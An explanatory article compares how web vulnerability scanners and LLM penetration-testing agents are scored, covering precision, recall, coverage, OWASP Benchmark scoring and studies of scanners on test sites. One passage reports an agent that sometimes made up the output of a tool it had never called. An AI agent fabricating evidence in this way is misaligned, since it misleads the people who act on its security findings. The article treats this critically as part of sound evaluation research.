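# Scoring LLM penetration testers by precision and coverage, as web vulnerability scanners are scored

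## What do web scanners and LLM penetration testers do, and how can their reports be wrong?

A web vulnerability is a flaw in a website or web application that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as read other customers' records or act under another user's name. Organisations now use software for much of the work of finding these flaws before attackers do. Two kinds of program can search from outside, by sending requests to the running application as a visitor would. Web scanners, or DAST (dynamic application security testing) tools, follow a fixed procedure. LLM penetration testers, or agents, use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide what to try next. Both can report flaws that do not exist and miss real ones.

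### Flaws and the lists that name them

Three types of flaw are very common in tests of these tools. SQL injection occurs when an application puts a user's text into a database command and the database runs some of that text as instructions. Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser as though the application had sent it. Broken access control means the application fails to enforce limits on what each user may see or do, so one customer can, for example, open another's invoice.

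Most evaluators take a common vocabulary for such types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list published by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A weakness is thus a type of mistake that can occur as a vulnerability in a particular product. Each type has an arbitrary number. MITRE's *CWE-89* covers SQL injection and lists its possible consequences as reading, changing or deleting data, getting past a login, and sometimes running commands on the system.

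The OWASP Top 10 is a much coarser list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts 248 of the 968 CWEs then in MITRE's dictionary into ten broad risks. Broken access control comes first. SQL injection and XSS both fall under the fifth risk, Injection, although OWASP describes XSS as frequent and low in impact and SQL injection as rarer and high in impact.

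### A scanner's three modules and an agent's loop

*Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a scanner into three modules. The crawler starts from a set of addresses, fetches those pages, follows their links, and notes every place where the application accepts input, such as form fields and file uploads. The attacker module sends each input values likely to trigger each type of flaw the scanner tests for. The analysis module examines the pages returned. For example, if the response to an SQL injection test contains a database error message, the module may infer that the application has an SQL injection flaw.

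That inference can produce many false alarms, since an error message may have a harmless cause. Any module can cause a scanner to miss a flaw. The attacker module may lack the right value, or the analysis module may not recognise a reply that reveals the flaw. Doupé and colleagues still regard the crawler as the most critical part, because a scanner with a poor attacker module might miss a vulnerability, but one whose crawler cannot reach the vulnerability will surely miss it.

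An agent has no such fixed sequence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent observes the current state (a page or a tool's output, for example), selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to choose the next step. It may repeat this loop many times before it produces any final output. On a search page, for example, it might send an unusual query, notice that the reply looks different, guess that the input reaches the database, test the guess another way, and then either write up a finding or drop the idea. An agent can also run a conventional scanner as one of its actions, so the two kinds of tool overlap, and an agent that does not check the scanner's results can pass on its false alarms.

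The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and passes results back and forth. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace its development from 2023, when the model only gave advice and a person typed every command, to systems that operate the tools themselves and often split the work among several specialised agents. The scaffold also affects a tester's errors. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran different scaffolds on the same model and found that one produced more real findings and more false ones, while another reported few findings, most of them correct.

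Agents can also go wrong in ways that a scanner's modules rarely can. He et al. cite an agent for hacking competitions that sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never called. A finding based on such output would be a false alarm that appeared to have supporting evidence. A model's replies also vary, so small differences early in a run can lead the agent to a quite different part of the application. Conde et al. therefore treat a single run as a poor guide to what an agent can find.

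Web scanners and LLM penetration testers both automate part of the penetration test, a service in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission and give the client a report. Knowles, Baron and McGarr's *Penetration testing market survey* describes the report as detailing any vulnerabilities found, so that the client can set priorities. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance for its digital services, says the report should explain how severe the weaknesses are and how easily someone could exploit them. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting*, an industry template, asks for a summary for managers and a technical part covering the weaknesses found by scanners and by hand, the attempts to confirm them by exploitation (including the targets where the attempt failed), and the remedies. Breaking in is one step in producing this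 report, and the client wants the report to list every flaw.

### Counting true and false findings

An evaluator scores a report by comparing its findings with the ground truth, the list of vulnerabilities known to exist in the target. A finding that matches a listed vulnerability is a true positive (TP), and a finding that matches none is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A listed vulnerability that the report omits is a false negative (FN). A true negative (TN) is a harmless case that the tool correctly did not flag.

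True negatives are hard to count because nobody can say how many harmless places an ordinary application has. An evaluator can count them only by preparing test cases and deciding the right answer to each beforehand. The OWASP Benchmark, a suite of test cases for security tools, includes harmless cases for this purpose. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a study of a scanner for applications built on LLMs, also specified in advance where the scanner should and should not raise an alarm. Conde and colleagues, who score agents on whole applications, define only the other three outcomes.

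Five measures follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of reported findings that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of known vulnerabilities that the report contains. Another name for it is the true-positive rate.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of harmless test cases that the tool wrongly reported.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one, so that a tool cannot make up for terrible precision by reporting everything.
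- F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall). This is a version of the same average that gives precision more weight.

If an application has 20 known vulnerabilities and a report lists 12 findings, of which 9 are real, the report has 9 true positives, 3 false positives and 11 false negatives. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/20, or 45%. Its F1 score is about 0.56 and its F0.5 score is about 0.66.

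The false-positive rate is undefined here because the example contains no harmless test cases. If the evaluator had planted 60 of them and the three false alarms had been on those cases, the rate would be 3/60, or 5%. With 600 planted cases, it would be 0.5%. The report would be the same in both situations, and a quarter of its findings would still be false, so the false-positive rate is not the same as 1 minus precision.

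Two other imaginary reports on the same application show how the averages work. One tool reports 6 findings, all real, and another reports 40, of which 16 are real.

| Report | Findings | Real | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 9 | 75% | 45% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cautious tool | 6 | 6 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Talkative tool | 40 | 16 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

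The original report scores highest on F1 and the cautious one scores lowest. On F0.5, the cautious report scores slightly higher than the original, and the talkative one scores far lower. Neither ranking is more correct, because choosing an average means judging which kind of error does more harm.

A false positive wastes the reader's time, because somebody has to read the finding, try to reproduce it, and establish that nothing is wrong. With the tool that reports more findings, this happens 24 times. NIST, the American standards agency, warned in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that application scanners typically have high false-positive rates and that people must interpret the results to identify the real vulnerabilities. One agent that Conde and colleagues tested had a precision of about 81%, but they note that it could still produce substantial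 noise in a large deployment. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* treats precision as the number that a security team's manager cares about.

A false negative has no immediate effect on the reader, but the flaw stays in the application and its owner may feel safer for having run the test. Doupé and colleagues warn against this false sense of security. False negatives are also harder to notice than false positives, because checking a finding will usually expose a false positive, but nothing in the report points to a flaw it omits. NIST suggests running several scanners or adding other forms of testing, which may catch some of the flaws one scanner missed but cannot show that none remain.

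All of these figures depend on what belongs in the ground truth and what counts as one finding, which the formulas don't specify. The scanner in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, but the paper argues that no attack had got through in the scanner's three misses, so an alarm would have been wrong. OWASP observes that human testers tend to list a vulnerability once however often it recurs, while automated tools list every instance. Suppose that one of the 9 real flaws in the example recurs on ten pages and a scanner lists all ten. The report now has 21 findings, 18 of them real, so its precision rises from 75% to 86% although the scanner has found no additional flaws. Conde and colleagues avoid this by crediting each known vulnerability at most once and counting repeats separately as duplicates.

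### Three things called coverage

The word "coverage" causes confusion because evaluators use it for three different quantities. Sometimes it means recall. Class coverage is the number of kinds of vulnerability a tool finds, usually counted in CWE or OWASP categories. Surface coverage is how much of the application's pages, inputs, states or code the tool reached. Conde and colleagues use all three senses. They recommend F0.5 where avoiding false alarms matters more than "maximizing coverage" (recall), report "CWE coverage" (class), and instruct their agents to aim for "maximum application coverage" (surface).

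In the worked example, recall is 45%, but that figure does not determine class coverage or how much of the application the tool reached. The 9 real findings might all be XSS, which would be a class coverage of one, or they might belong to nine different CWEs. The tool might have visited every page and failed to recognise 11 flaws, or it might have recognised every flaw it reached but never got past the login. A better crawler would help in the second case but would do little in the first.

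Class coverage also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the classes. A tool that finds XSS but never SQL injection can still get credit for the Injection category in the OWASP Top 10, while a count by CWE would reveal that it misses SQL injection. CWE counts can be inconsistent, though, because, as OWASP points out, several CWEs can describe one common vulnerability and different testers may choose different ones.

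These definitions also apply to agents, because they require only a list of real vulnerabilities and a list of findings, which an agent can write as well as a scanner can. But evaluators have mostly measured agents by their success rate. In 11 of the 19 benchmarks that He and colleagues surveyed, the main metric is either pass or fail on each task or the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of several attempts. A pass usually means that the agent carried out one particular attack and a checker confirmed it, often because the agent had obtained a secret string, called a flag, hidden in the target. The success rate doesn't count false alarms or the other flaws in the same application. Evaluators report both kinds of error for scanners but mostly not for agents, even though the person who has to act on the findings faces the same two risks from both.

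## How does the OWASP Benchmark turn a scanner's output into a score?

The OWASP Benchmark is a free Java web application made up entirely of tests. Some of its pages contain a real flaw, and others contain a decoy, which is code that looks vulnerable but is not. The decoys make it possible to measure a tool's false-positive rate. A program included with the suite compares the tool's findings with the right answers and calculates a score, normally between 0 and 100.

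### The test cases and their answers

Version 1.2 has 2,740 test cases in 11 categories, according to OWASP's project page. Each case is a servlet, a small Java program that answers requests at its own web address, and contains one intended weakness of one CWE type.

| Category | CWE | Cases | The weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 89 | 504 | A user's text runs as part of a database command |
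| Weak randomness | 330 | 493 | Values that should be unpredictable can be guessed |
| XSS | 79 | 455 | A user's text runs as a script in someone's browser |
| Path traversal | 22 | 268 | A user's text leads to files outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 78 | 251 | A user's text runs as an operating-system command |
| Weak cryptography | 327 | 246 | The encryption method is breakable |
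| Weak hashing | 328 | 236 | The method for fingerprinting data is breakable |
| Trust boundary violation | 501 | 126 | Unchecked data sits among data the application trusts |
| Secure cookie flag | 614 | 67 | A cookie may travel over an unencrypted connection |
| LDAP injection | 90 | 59 | A user's text changes a query to a directory of users |
| XPath injection | 643 | 35 | A user's text changes a query to an XML document |

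Weak cryptography, weak hashing, weak randomness and trust boundary violations are hard for web scanners to detect because they are properties of the code that often leave little trace in a page's response. These four categories account for 1,101 cases, or 40%. No category tests whether one customer can open another's invoice, although broken access control, which includes this flaw, comes first in OWASP's own list of risks.

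In many of the decoys, the page accepts text from the browser, as a vulnerable page would, but the code replaces that text with a fixed value before building the database command. The command may still be badly constructed, but no visitor can influence it, so a tool that reports the case gets a false positive. According to OWASP's archived wiki, these cases cause trouble for static tools, which read source code, but not for dynamic scanners, which report only what appears exploitable. A decoy that misleads a static tool may therefore be easy for a web scanner, because the page does not react to the scanner's input.

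Each version of the suite comes with a public answer key, a spreadsheet that shows every test case's name, category and CWE number, and whether the weakness is real.

The current version of the OWASP Benchmark, 1.2, dates from June 2016. OWASP released version 1.0 in April 2015 with about 21,000 test cases, but nobody could run it as an application, so it suited only static tools. Version 1.1 followed a month later and put both real flaws and decoys in every category. For version 1.2, the developers made every case run and cut the number of cases so that scanners would not take too long or run out of memory. The archived wiki describes plans for a version 1.3 with new categories and web services, but the newer project page still lists 1.2 as the latest, with "constant tweaks" since. OWASP has also started a separate Python edition. In *ZAP -> Owasp BenchMark*, Jaden V (2026), a user of the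 scanner ZAP, was still scoring ZAP 2.17.0 against the 1.2 answer file in April 2026.

### From findings to a score

Scoring begins with a parser, a small program that reads one tool's report format. For each test case, it checks whether the tool reported the expected type of weakness at that case's address. A decoy counts as a false positive if the tool reports it and a true negative if it doesn't.

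The scorecard program then computes each category's true-positive rate (TPR) over the real cases and false-positive rate (FPR) over the decoys. The category's score is TPR minus FPR, multiplied by 100. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so the 35 XPath cases count as much as the 504 SQL injection cases.

TPR minus FPR is called Youden's index, a measure from the evaluation of medical tests. Textbooks usually write it as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is TPR and specificity is 1 − FPR. In OWASP's example, a tool with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.05 has an index of 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93 and a score of 93.

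OWASP explains the choice with two useless tools. One flags every case, real flaws and decoys alike, so both its rates are 100%, while the other flags nothing, so both its rates are 0%. Both tools score 0 because their two rates are equal. A tool that tossed a coin for each case would also score about 0, with both rates near 50%. On a chart with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side, all three tools lie on the diagonal, which OWASP calls the "guess line", and a tool's score is its height above that line. A tool that reported decoys more often than real flaws would fall below the line and have a negative score.

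The tool that flags everything would do better under F1. The command injection category has 126 real cases and 125 decoys, so the tool would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the three imaginary reports in the previous section.

According to the wiki, the scorecard program ignores weaknesses in categories outside the suite, as well as weaknesses of a listed type that the tool reports on a case meant for another type. If a scanner wrongly reports XSS on an SQL injection page, for example, its score does not change. A scanner's report can therefore contain more false alarms than its scorecard shows. OWASP says these false positives are mainly a problem with dynamic tools and that it was considering how to count them.

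### Why the same score can mean very different precision

Unlike Youden's index, precision depends on how many real flaws and harmless cases the target contains. Suppose the tool from OWASP's example, with its TPR of 0.98 and FPR of 0.05, tests two targets that each have 1,000 harmless cases. The first target has 1,000 real flaws, and the second has 10.

| | 1,000 real, 1,000 decoys | 10 real, 1,000 harmless |
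|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported (on average) | 980 | 9.8 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |
| Youden's index | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The tool has the same TPR and FPR on both targets, but one finding in twenty is false on the first and about five in six are false on the second. In general, precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR × h), where h is the number of harmless places for each real flaw. For this tool, precision falls to one half when h reaches 19.6.

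In the benchmark's larger categories, h is close to 1. It is presumably much higher in a real application, since most inputs on most sites are safe, but nobody can count the harmless places exactly, which is also why evaluators cannot compute Youden's index for an agent on an ordinary application. A scanner with a high benchmark score can therefore still produce a report that is mostly false alarms. A buyer would need to know the scanner's false-positive rate separately, and even a rate of 5% may be far too high.

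Independence from the mix of real flaws and decoys is also the index's main advantage. Doubling the number of decoys would lower every tool's precision, even though the tools were the same, but would leave the index about the same. Youden's index is suited to measuring how well a tool separates real flaws from decoys. Someone reading a report needs precision, because they want to know how many of the findings are worth investigating.

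### Research on choosing a metric

Marco Vieira of the University of Coimbra and his colleagues have studied this choice for vulnerability detection tools. In the keynote talk *Advances on the Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, Vieira (2019) presented a benchmark built from 21 small web services. The researchers made extra versions of each service, including one with no known flaws and others with a single vulnerable database query. This gave 80 services and versions with 158 vulnerable inputs. They ran four penetration-testing tools, three commercial and one from their own university, and hid which result belonged to which tool. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the talk.

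| Tool | Real flaws found (of 158) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS1 | 51 | 61 | 46% | 32% | 0.38 |
| VS2 | 38 | 60 | 39% | 24% | 0.30 |
| VS3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 2% | 0.04 |
| VS4 | 38 | 29 | 57% | 24% | 0.34 |

VS3 reported only three flaws, all real, so it ranks first on precision and last on everything else. VS1 ranks first on recall and F1, though more than half its findings were false. The only easy comparison is between VS2 and VS4, because they found the same number of flaws and VS4 raised half as many false alarms. Vieira concluded that the tools were not very effective even for a well-known type of flaw.

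The talk also gives a "% FP" for each tool (54.46% for VS1), but this is 1 minus precision, so it isn't comparable to OWASP's false-positive rate.

Nuno Antunes and Vieira had already studied how to choose metrics in *On the Metrics for Benchmarking Vulnerability Detection Tools* (2015), which considered alternatives to the usual metrics and applied a formal method for decisions with several criteria. Both also worked on *A Multi-Criteria Analysis of Benchmark Results With Expert Support for Security Tools*, in which Martínez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) argue that evaluators usually oversimplify by relying on one metric, which can bias the choice of tool. They instead ask several experts to compare the importance of each pair of metrics in a given situation. They combine the answers, giving more influence to experts who know the metrics and the situation well, and use the resulting weights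 to rank the tools.

The team published the experts' preferences as a dataset, *Relative importance of Recall, Precision, F-Measure, Informedness, and Markedness metrics* (Martínez Raga, Ruiz García and colleagues, 2021). It covers four situations, from "business critical" to "minimum effort". Informedness is another name for Youden's index. Markedness, its counterpart for someone reading the report, is the share of alarms that are right plus the share of unflagged cases that are harmless, minus 1. In the example above, informedness is 0.93 on both targets, but markedness falls from 0.93 to 0.16.

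This approach makes the judgement visible, but the weights are still opinions. A company with two people to check findings may reasonably give precision more weight than one with twenty. If an evaluator publishes the four counts, readers can choose their own weights. OWASP's scorecard includes these counts for every category, but it does not include precision.

### What dynamic scanners have scored

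The most detailed published scores for a dynamic scanner are for ZAP (Zed Attack Proxy), a widely used free tool. In *Security Testing Framework for Web Applications*, Potti, Chen and Sun (2025) ran ZAP 2.12.0 and 2.13.0, the two latest versions at the time, against version 1.2 of the suite and reported scores for five vulnerability categories.

| Category | Real cases / decoys | 2.12.0: found / false alarms | 2.12.0: score | 2.13.0: found / false alarms | 2.13.0: score |
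|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 126 / 125 | 79 / 0 | 62.7 | 71 / 15 | 44.3 |
| Path traversal | 133 / 135 | 18 / 0 | 13.5 | 20 / 0 | 15.0 |
| Secure cookie flag | 36 / 31 | 23 / 0 | 63.9 | 34 / 0 | 94.4 |
| SQL injection | 272 / 232 | 187 / 2 | 67.9 | 203 / 8 | 71.2 |
| XSS | 246 / 209 | 214 / 0 | 87.0 | 186 / 0 | 75.6 |

Almost all of ZAP's errors were missed flaws. On path traversal, both versions had 100% precision but missed about 85% of the real cases, so a buyer who looked only at precision would have thought the result perfect. On other targets, false alarms could be the larger problem. Version 2.13.0 had 83% precision on command injection, but with the same true and false positive rates, its precision would be about 4% on a target with 10 real flaws and 1,000 harmless places.

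Potti and colleagues conclude that ZAP 2.13.0 was consistently better, but in their own figures it did worse on command injection and XSS. Which version leads overall depends on the averaging method. The mean of the five category scores is 59.0 for the older version and 60.1 for the newer one, but pooling all the cases and computing one pair of rates puts the older version ahead, 63.8 to 60.1. The newer version found 11 more cookie flaws and 28 fewer XSS flaws, but the cookie category is so small that each flaw in it moves the mean almost seven times as much as an XSS flaw does. If ZAP scored zero on the six categories that the paper leaves out, the mean over all 11 would be about 27 for either version.

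ZAP's developers run their scanner against the command injection cases every day. In September 2026 their page showed 193 passes out of 251 and a score of 77%. That score is the share of cases ZAP got right, including decoys on which it correctly reported nothing, so a scanner that never reported anything would get 50%. All 58 failures were missed flaws, so ZAP found 68 of the 126 real cases and raised no false alarms. Its score by OWASP's method, Youden's index, would be about 54.

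The misses also came in blocks. ZAP missed the first 20 real cases on the list and found the next nine. Neighbouring cases evidently share features that determine whether the scanner finds them, so 126 cases provide much less evidence than 126 unrelated flaws would.

Settings can explain part of a score. Many test cases take their input from cookies or from the headers that a browser sends with each request, and OWASP tells ZAP's users to turn on testing of both. It also advises them to run the crawler twice, because the first pass misses some pages for an unknown reason. The parser can also affect the score. Jaden V, who was new to ZAP, checked the cookie cases by hand and concluded that the scanner had detected all of them, though the scorecard showed less than 100%. The user guessed that the scorecard program skipped alerts that ZAP had rated as low risk. In the same user's tests, ZAP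 found no LDAP injection even after several kinds of crawl, which a parsing problem doesn't seem to explain.

Many dynamic scanners have had trouble finishing the test. OWASP's archived wiki says "we haven't been able to get a full/clean run" from most of the free and commercial ones. The newer page says that a clean run can be difficult, that ZAP tends to freeze before it completes the whole suite, and that the developers had to scan one test area at a time. A published score may therefore combine several partial scans, or may reflect a crash as much as a failure to recognise flaws. OWASP asks anyone who publishes results to state the tool's version, every change to its settings and rules, and the steps for repeating the run. It says it won't recognise results that others cannot easily reproduce.

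### Disputed labels and perfect scores

Experts have disagreed about some of the benchmark's right answers. Early versions of the suite included pages that put a cookie's value into the page without making it safe. OWASP's team labelled these as decoys because, it reasoned, an attacker would already need an XSS flaw to set the victim's cookie. The makers of Fortify, Burp and Arachni objected that cookies were a valid route for an attack. OWASP decided that both sides had good arguments and removed the cases in August 2015. Until then, tools lost points for reporting them. The team is more certain that header names are an invalid route for XSS, and said it planned to add cases that use them as decoys.

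Another dispute concerns dead code, which can never run. Checkmarx, which sells a static tool, reports flaws in dead code because, in its experience, security experts want developers to fix them. In its instructions on OWASP's page, Checkmarx says that this lowers its score and explains how to turn the behaviour off. Elsewhere in the archived wiki, OWASP says the suite contains no dead code, at least not intentionally. Web scanners cannot detect dead code, so this dispute does not affect them, but it shows how a vendor can raise a score by changing what the tool reports without making it better at finding flaws.

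Public answers make such adjustments easier, because a vendor can see every case its tool got wrong and change the tool until the errors disappear. OWASP permits "simple tweaks" that others can repeat and objects to teaching a tool about the application, but the boundary between the two is unclear. One of OWASP's tips for speeding up ZAP is to disable all tests except those for four of the categories. OWASP calls this "a bit like cheating" because nobody would do it on a normal site.

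Some vendors advertise a score of 100%, which means that the tool reported every real case and no decoys on a fixed set of pages whose answers have been available for a decade. An excellent tool could get this score, but so could one tuned to the suite, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. The score also leaves out the stray findings that the scorecard program ignores. Outsiders may find the claim hard to check, since the licences of commercial tools can forbid users to publish results. OWASP has not released its results for named commercial products, only anonymous scorecards and an average for six static tools from 2016.

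Even an honestly earned perfect score would be weak evidence of how a scanner would perform on a harder target. OWASP acknowledges that most of its test cases are considerably simpler than real applications, and that some may use patterns that are rare in real code. ZAP's developers complain that some test applications, by contrast, test for flaws that modern browsers now block or that no automated scanner could realistically find. OWASP says the suite is meant to make tools' capabilities explicit, so that users can decide which tools to use, how to use them and what results to expect. The scores for individual categories serve that purpose best. For instance, ZAP's results on path traversal are a good reason to test for that flaw in some other way.

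The suite hardly tests a scanner's crawler. OWASP found that ZAP's ordinary crawler reached 99% or 100% of the test cases, because each has its own linked page. Real applications put pages behind logins, forms and sequences of steps, so a scanner that scores well here may never reach the flaws on those pages.

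## What did tests on realistic applications show about scanners' coverage?

Unlike the OWASP Benchmark, a working site tests a scanner's crawler as well as its ability to recognise flaws. Several groups of researchers have therefore run scanners on such sites and compared the reports with the known flaws. In two studies eight years apart, no scanner found more than half of the flaws on the best-known of these sites. The scanners never reached some of the flaws they missed, and they failed to report others that they had reached or even exploited.

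### WackoPicko

Doupé and colleagues wrote WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site, to test scanners on a realistic target whose flaws they knew. Users can upload pictures, comment on them and buy high-quality copies. The site has sixteen deliberate flaws, six of which only a logged-in user can exploit. No existing target suited the researchers. Training applications such as WebGoat are built to teach security and are often unlike real sites. Vendors may have tuned their scanners to other well-known test sites. An old release of a real program has reported flaws, but nobody knows how many unreported ones it also contains, so it cannot be used to measure a scanner's false-negative rate.

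Eleven scanners, eight commercial and three open-source, each ran with three levels of help. At the lowest level, a scanner received only the address of the front page. At the middle level, it also received a working login. At the highest level, it recorded the traffic while a person visited the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture, bought another and applied a coupon to the order.

Even with the most help, no scanner found more than six of the sixteen flaws, a recall of 37.5%. All eleven scanners missed the same eight flaws, while a group of students with average security skills found fifteen of the sixteen.

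| Flaw that no scanner reported | What happened |
|---|---|
| Easily guessed administrator password | One scanner, NTOSpider, logged in with it but did not report it |
| Predictable administrator session number | The number appears only after an administrator logs in, and the researchers gave the scanners no administrator account |
| Other users' profiles open to anyone who changes a number in the address | Three scanners changed the number, one of them to a valid value, but none could tell that the page should require a login |
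| Stored SQL injection in the registration form | Five scanners created accounts, as this flaw requires, but none detected it |
| Path traversal through picture uploads | No scanner could upload a picture until a person had shown it how, and then only two could |
| Stored XSS in a comment that needs a preview first | One scanner, WebInspect, posted a working script but did not report it |
| Paid pictures open to anyone with the link | A scanner would have to know that the pictures are for sale |
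| Coupon that works repeatedly on one order | A scanner would have to know what a coupon is for |

The clearest example of a vulnerability missed because of poor crawling is an XSS flaw behind a form made with Flash, an interactive web technology that browsers no longer support. No scanner found the flaw at the two lower levels of help, but six did once a person had led them to the page. Those six could already recognise the flaw, so a better attack module would not have helped them.

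WebInspect had already planted the script, so better crawling would not have prevented its miss. Doupé and colleagues suspect a time-saving shortcut. The preview page displayed the comment safely, so most scanners apparently treated the input as harmless and stopped testing it, although the final page was vulnerable.

The researchers gave each flaw separate points for how hard it is to detect and how hard it is to reach. The Flash flaw earned one point for detection and nine for reaching it from the front page, while the coupon flaw earned nine for each. They then added the points into one total per scanner, which again mixes the two abilities, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They also compared scanners without weights, ranking one above another only if it found every flaw the other did, with no more help, and did better on at least one. Many pairs had no winner. N-Stalker,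 for example, neither beat any scanner nor lost to one, because it found an unusual mix of flaws.

False alarms varied far more than recall did. At the lowest level of help, Acunetix found six flaws and raised one false alarm, while WebInspect found five and raised 215. Counting each real flaw once, precision was 86% for Acunetix and 2% for WebInspect. Most of the false alarms across all the scanners were reports that the server had revealed where it stores its files. Some scanners had submitted file names through forms such as the guestbook, then reported a leak when those names appeared on the resulting page. Some also reported ordinary link addresses as locations on the server's disk. WebInspect made both mistakes. One faulty rule can thus produce hundreds of false alarms, and a reader who understood the rule could dismiss them together much faster than 215 unrelated ones.

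Giving a scanner more help did not always reduce its false alarms. Between the lowest and highest levels of help, AppScan's false alarms rose from 11 to 26, while N-Stalker's fell from 5 to 0.

In *State of the Art* (2010), Bau and colleagues tested eight commercial scanners on old versions of Drupal, phpBB and WordPress, three popular programs for running websites and forums, and on a site they had built themselves. The scanners found over 60% of reflected XSS, in which the page sends the attacker's script straight back, but only 15% of stored XSS, in which the application saves the script and shows it to visitors later. A single recall figure for all XSS would have hidden this difference. None of the scanners found second-order SQL injection, in which the application saves the harmful text and later uses it in a database command. To detect a stored flaw, a scanner has to connect the text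 it submitted on one page with what happens on another, perhaps much later.

### Testing the crawler and the detector separately

The Web Input Vector Extractor Teaser (WIVET) tests only a scanner's crawler. It contains hard-to-find links and forms but no vulnerabilities, and the score is the percentage of those links and forms that the crawler visits. Doupé and colleagues used a version with 54 tests, 24 of which required the scanner to run or understand JavaScript. WebInspect, which had one of the best crawlers in the study, was the only scanner to pass all 24. It also raised by far the most false alarms.

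The Web Application Vulnerability Scanner Evaluation Project (WAVSEP) has 1,220 vulnerable test cases and 40 decoys but no crawling challenges, so its scores mostly reflect detection. One decoy is a login page that returns a server error for any invalid input, which can mislead a scanner that treats every such error as SQL injection. Two-thirds of the vulnerable cases (816) involve access to the server's files, so they dominate the overall detection rate. Reflected XSS has only seven decoys, so one false alarm changes its false-positive rate by 14 percentage points.

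NIST's 2008 functional specification for web scanners lists minimum abilities, such as detecting certain types of flaw, staying logged in and keeping false alarms acceptably low. Buyers and developers can check a scanner against these requirements, whereas WIVET and WAVSEP are ready-made targets to run it on.

*Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (Khalil, 2018) tested five open-source scanners and the commercial Burp Suite Pro on WIVET, WAVSEP and WackoPicko. The WackoPicko results below come from scans with adjusted settings. For some scanners, Khalil also visited pages by hand before the scan.

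| Scanner | WIVET tests passed (of 56) | WackoPicko flaws found (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Arachni | 53 | 6 |
| ZAP | 44 | 7 |
| Burp Suite Pro | 28 | 8 |
| Skipfish | 28 | 5 |
| Wapiti | 28 | 4 |
| Vega | 9 | 4 |

Arachni passed almost twice as many crawling tests as Burp but found fewer flaws, partly because Khalil had guided Burp to pages its crawler had missed. Guidance also helped explain misses, because if a scanner still missed a flaw after being shown the page, crawling was not its only problem. Burp and ZAP could upload pictures and post comments once Khalil had demonstrated both, yet they still missed the path traversal and the stored XSS in those features. They found the XSS behind the Flash form only after Khalil had visited the page.

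The eight WackoPicko flaws that all six scanners missed were the same eight as in 2010. Together, the six scanners found every vulnerable case on WAVSEP, so scanners had evidently become good at recognising standard flaws on simple pages. Khalil attributes the remaining misses on WackoPicko to its more complex features and to flaws that require an understanding of the site's purpose.

Settings and scoring rules also had large effects. Skipfish's detection rate on WAVSEP rose from 4% with default settings to 62.6% with adjusted ones. Khalil counted a flaw as missed if the scanner reported it under the wrong type, such as an SQL injection labelled as XSS. Khalil thinks this rule is the main reason the scores were much lower than those published by WAVSEP's creator, Shay Chen.

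Khalil's results don't show a consistent trade-off between missing flaws and raising false alarms. On WackoPicko, the scanners that found the most flaws also raised the most false alarms. On WAVSEP there was no such relationship. An earlier study by Suto (2010) found the reverse, that scanners that missed more flaws were also more likely to raise many false alarms. Some of this inconsistency may come from the counting, since Khalil counted any serious false alarm on WackoPicko but only false alarms on WAVSEP's 40 decoys.

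### Measuring how much code a scanner runs

Researchers who control an application's server can almost always measure surface coverage by recording which lines of code run during a scan. Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues (2012) use this measure in *Enemy of the State* but warn against reporting raw percentages. Some code runs only during installation or for administrators, and some can never run, so 10% coverage may be excellent for one application and horrible for another. They therefore report how much more code each scanner ran than wget, a simple program that downloads pages by following links.

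To isolate the crawler's effect, the researchers built a crawler that tracks changes in the application, such as a login or a new item in a shopping cart, and connected it to the attack component of an existing scanner, w3af. The new scanner and w3af therefore sent the same kinds of tests but explored the application differently.

| Application | Code run beyond wget: new scanner | Code run beyond wget: w3af | Real flaws: new scanner | Real flaws: w3af |
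|---|---|---|---|---|
| phpBB 2 | 38% | 1% | 3 | 1 |
| phpBB 3 | 115% | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| WackoPicko 2 | 242% | 101% | 5 | 5 |

The better crawler always ran more code, but this led to more findings on only two of the eight applications, phpBB 2 in the table and one other. The extra code may have contained no flaws, or the attack component may have been unable to recognise them. Skipfish had low coverage on Vanilla Forums, running slightly less code than wget, but still reported 15 real flaws, although 14 of them had the same cause.

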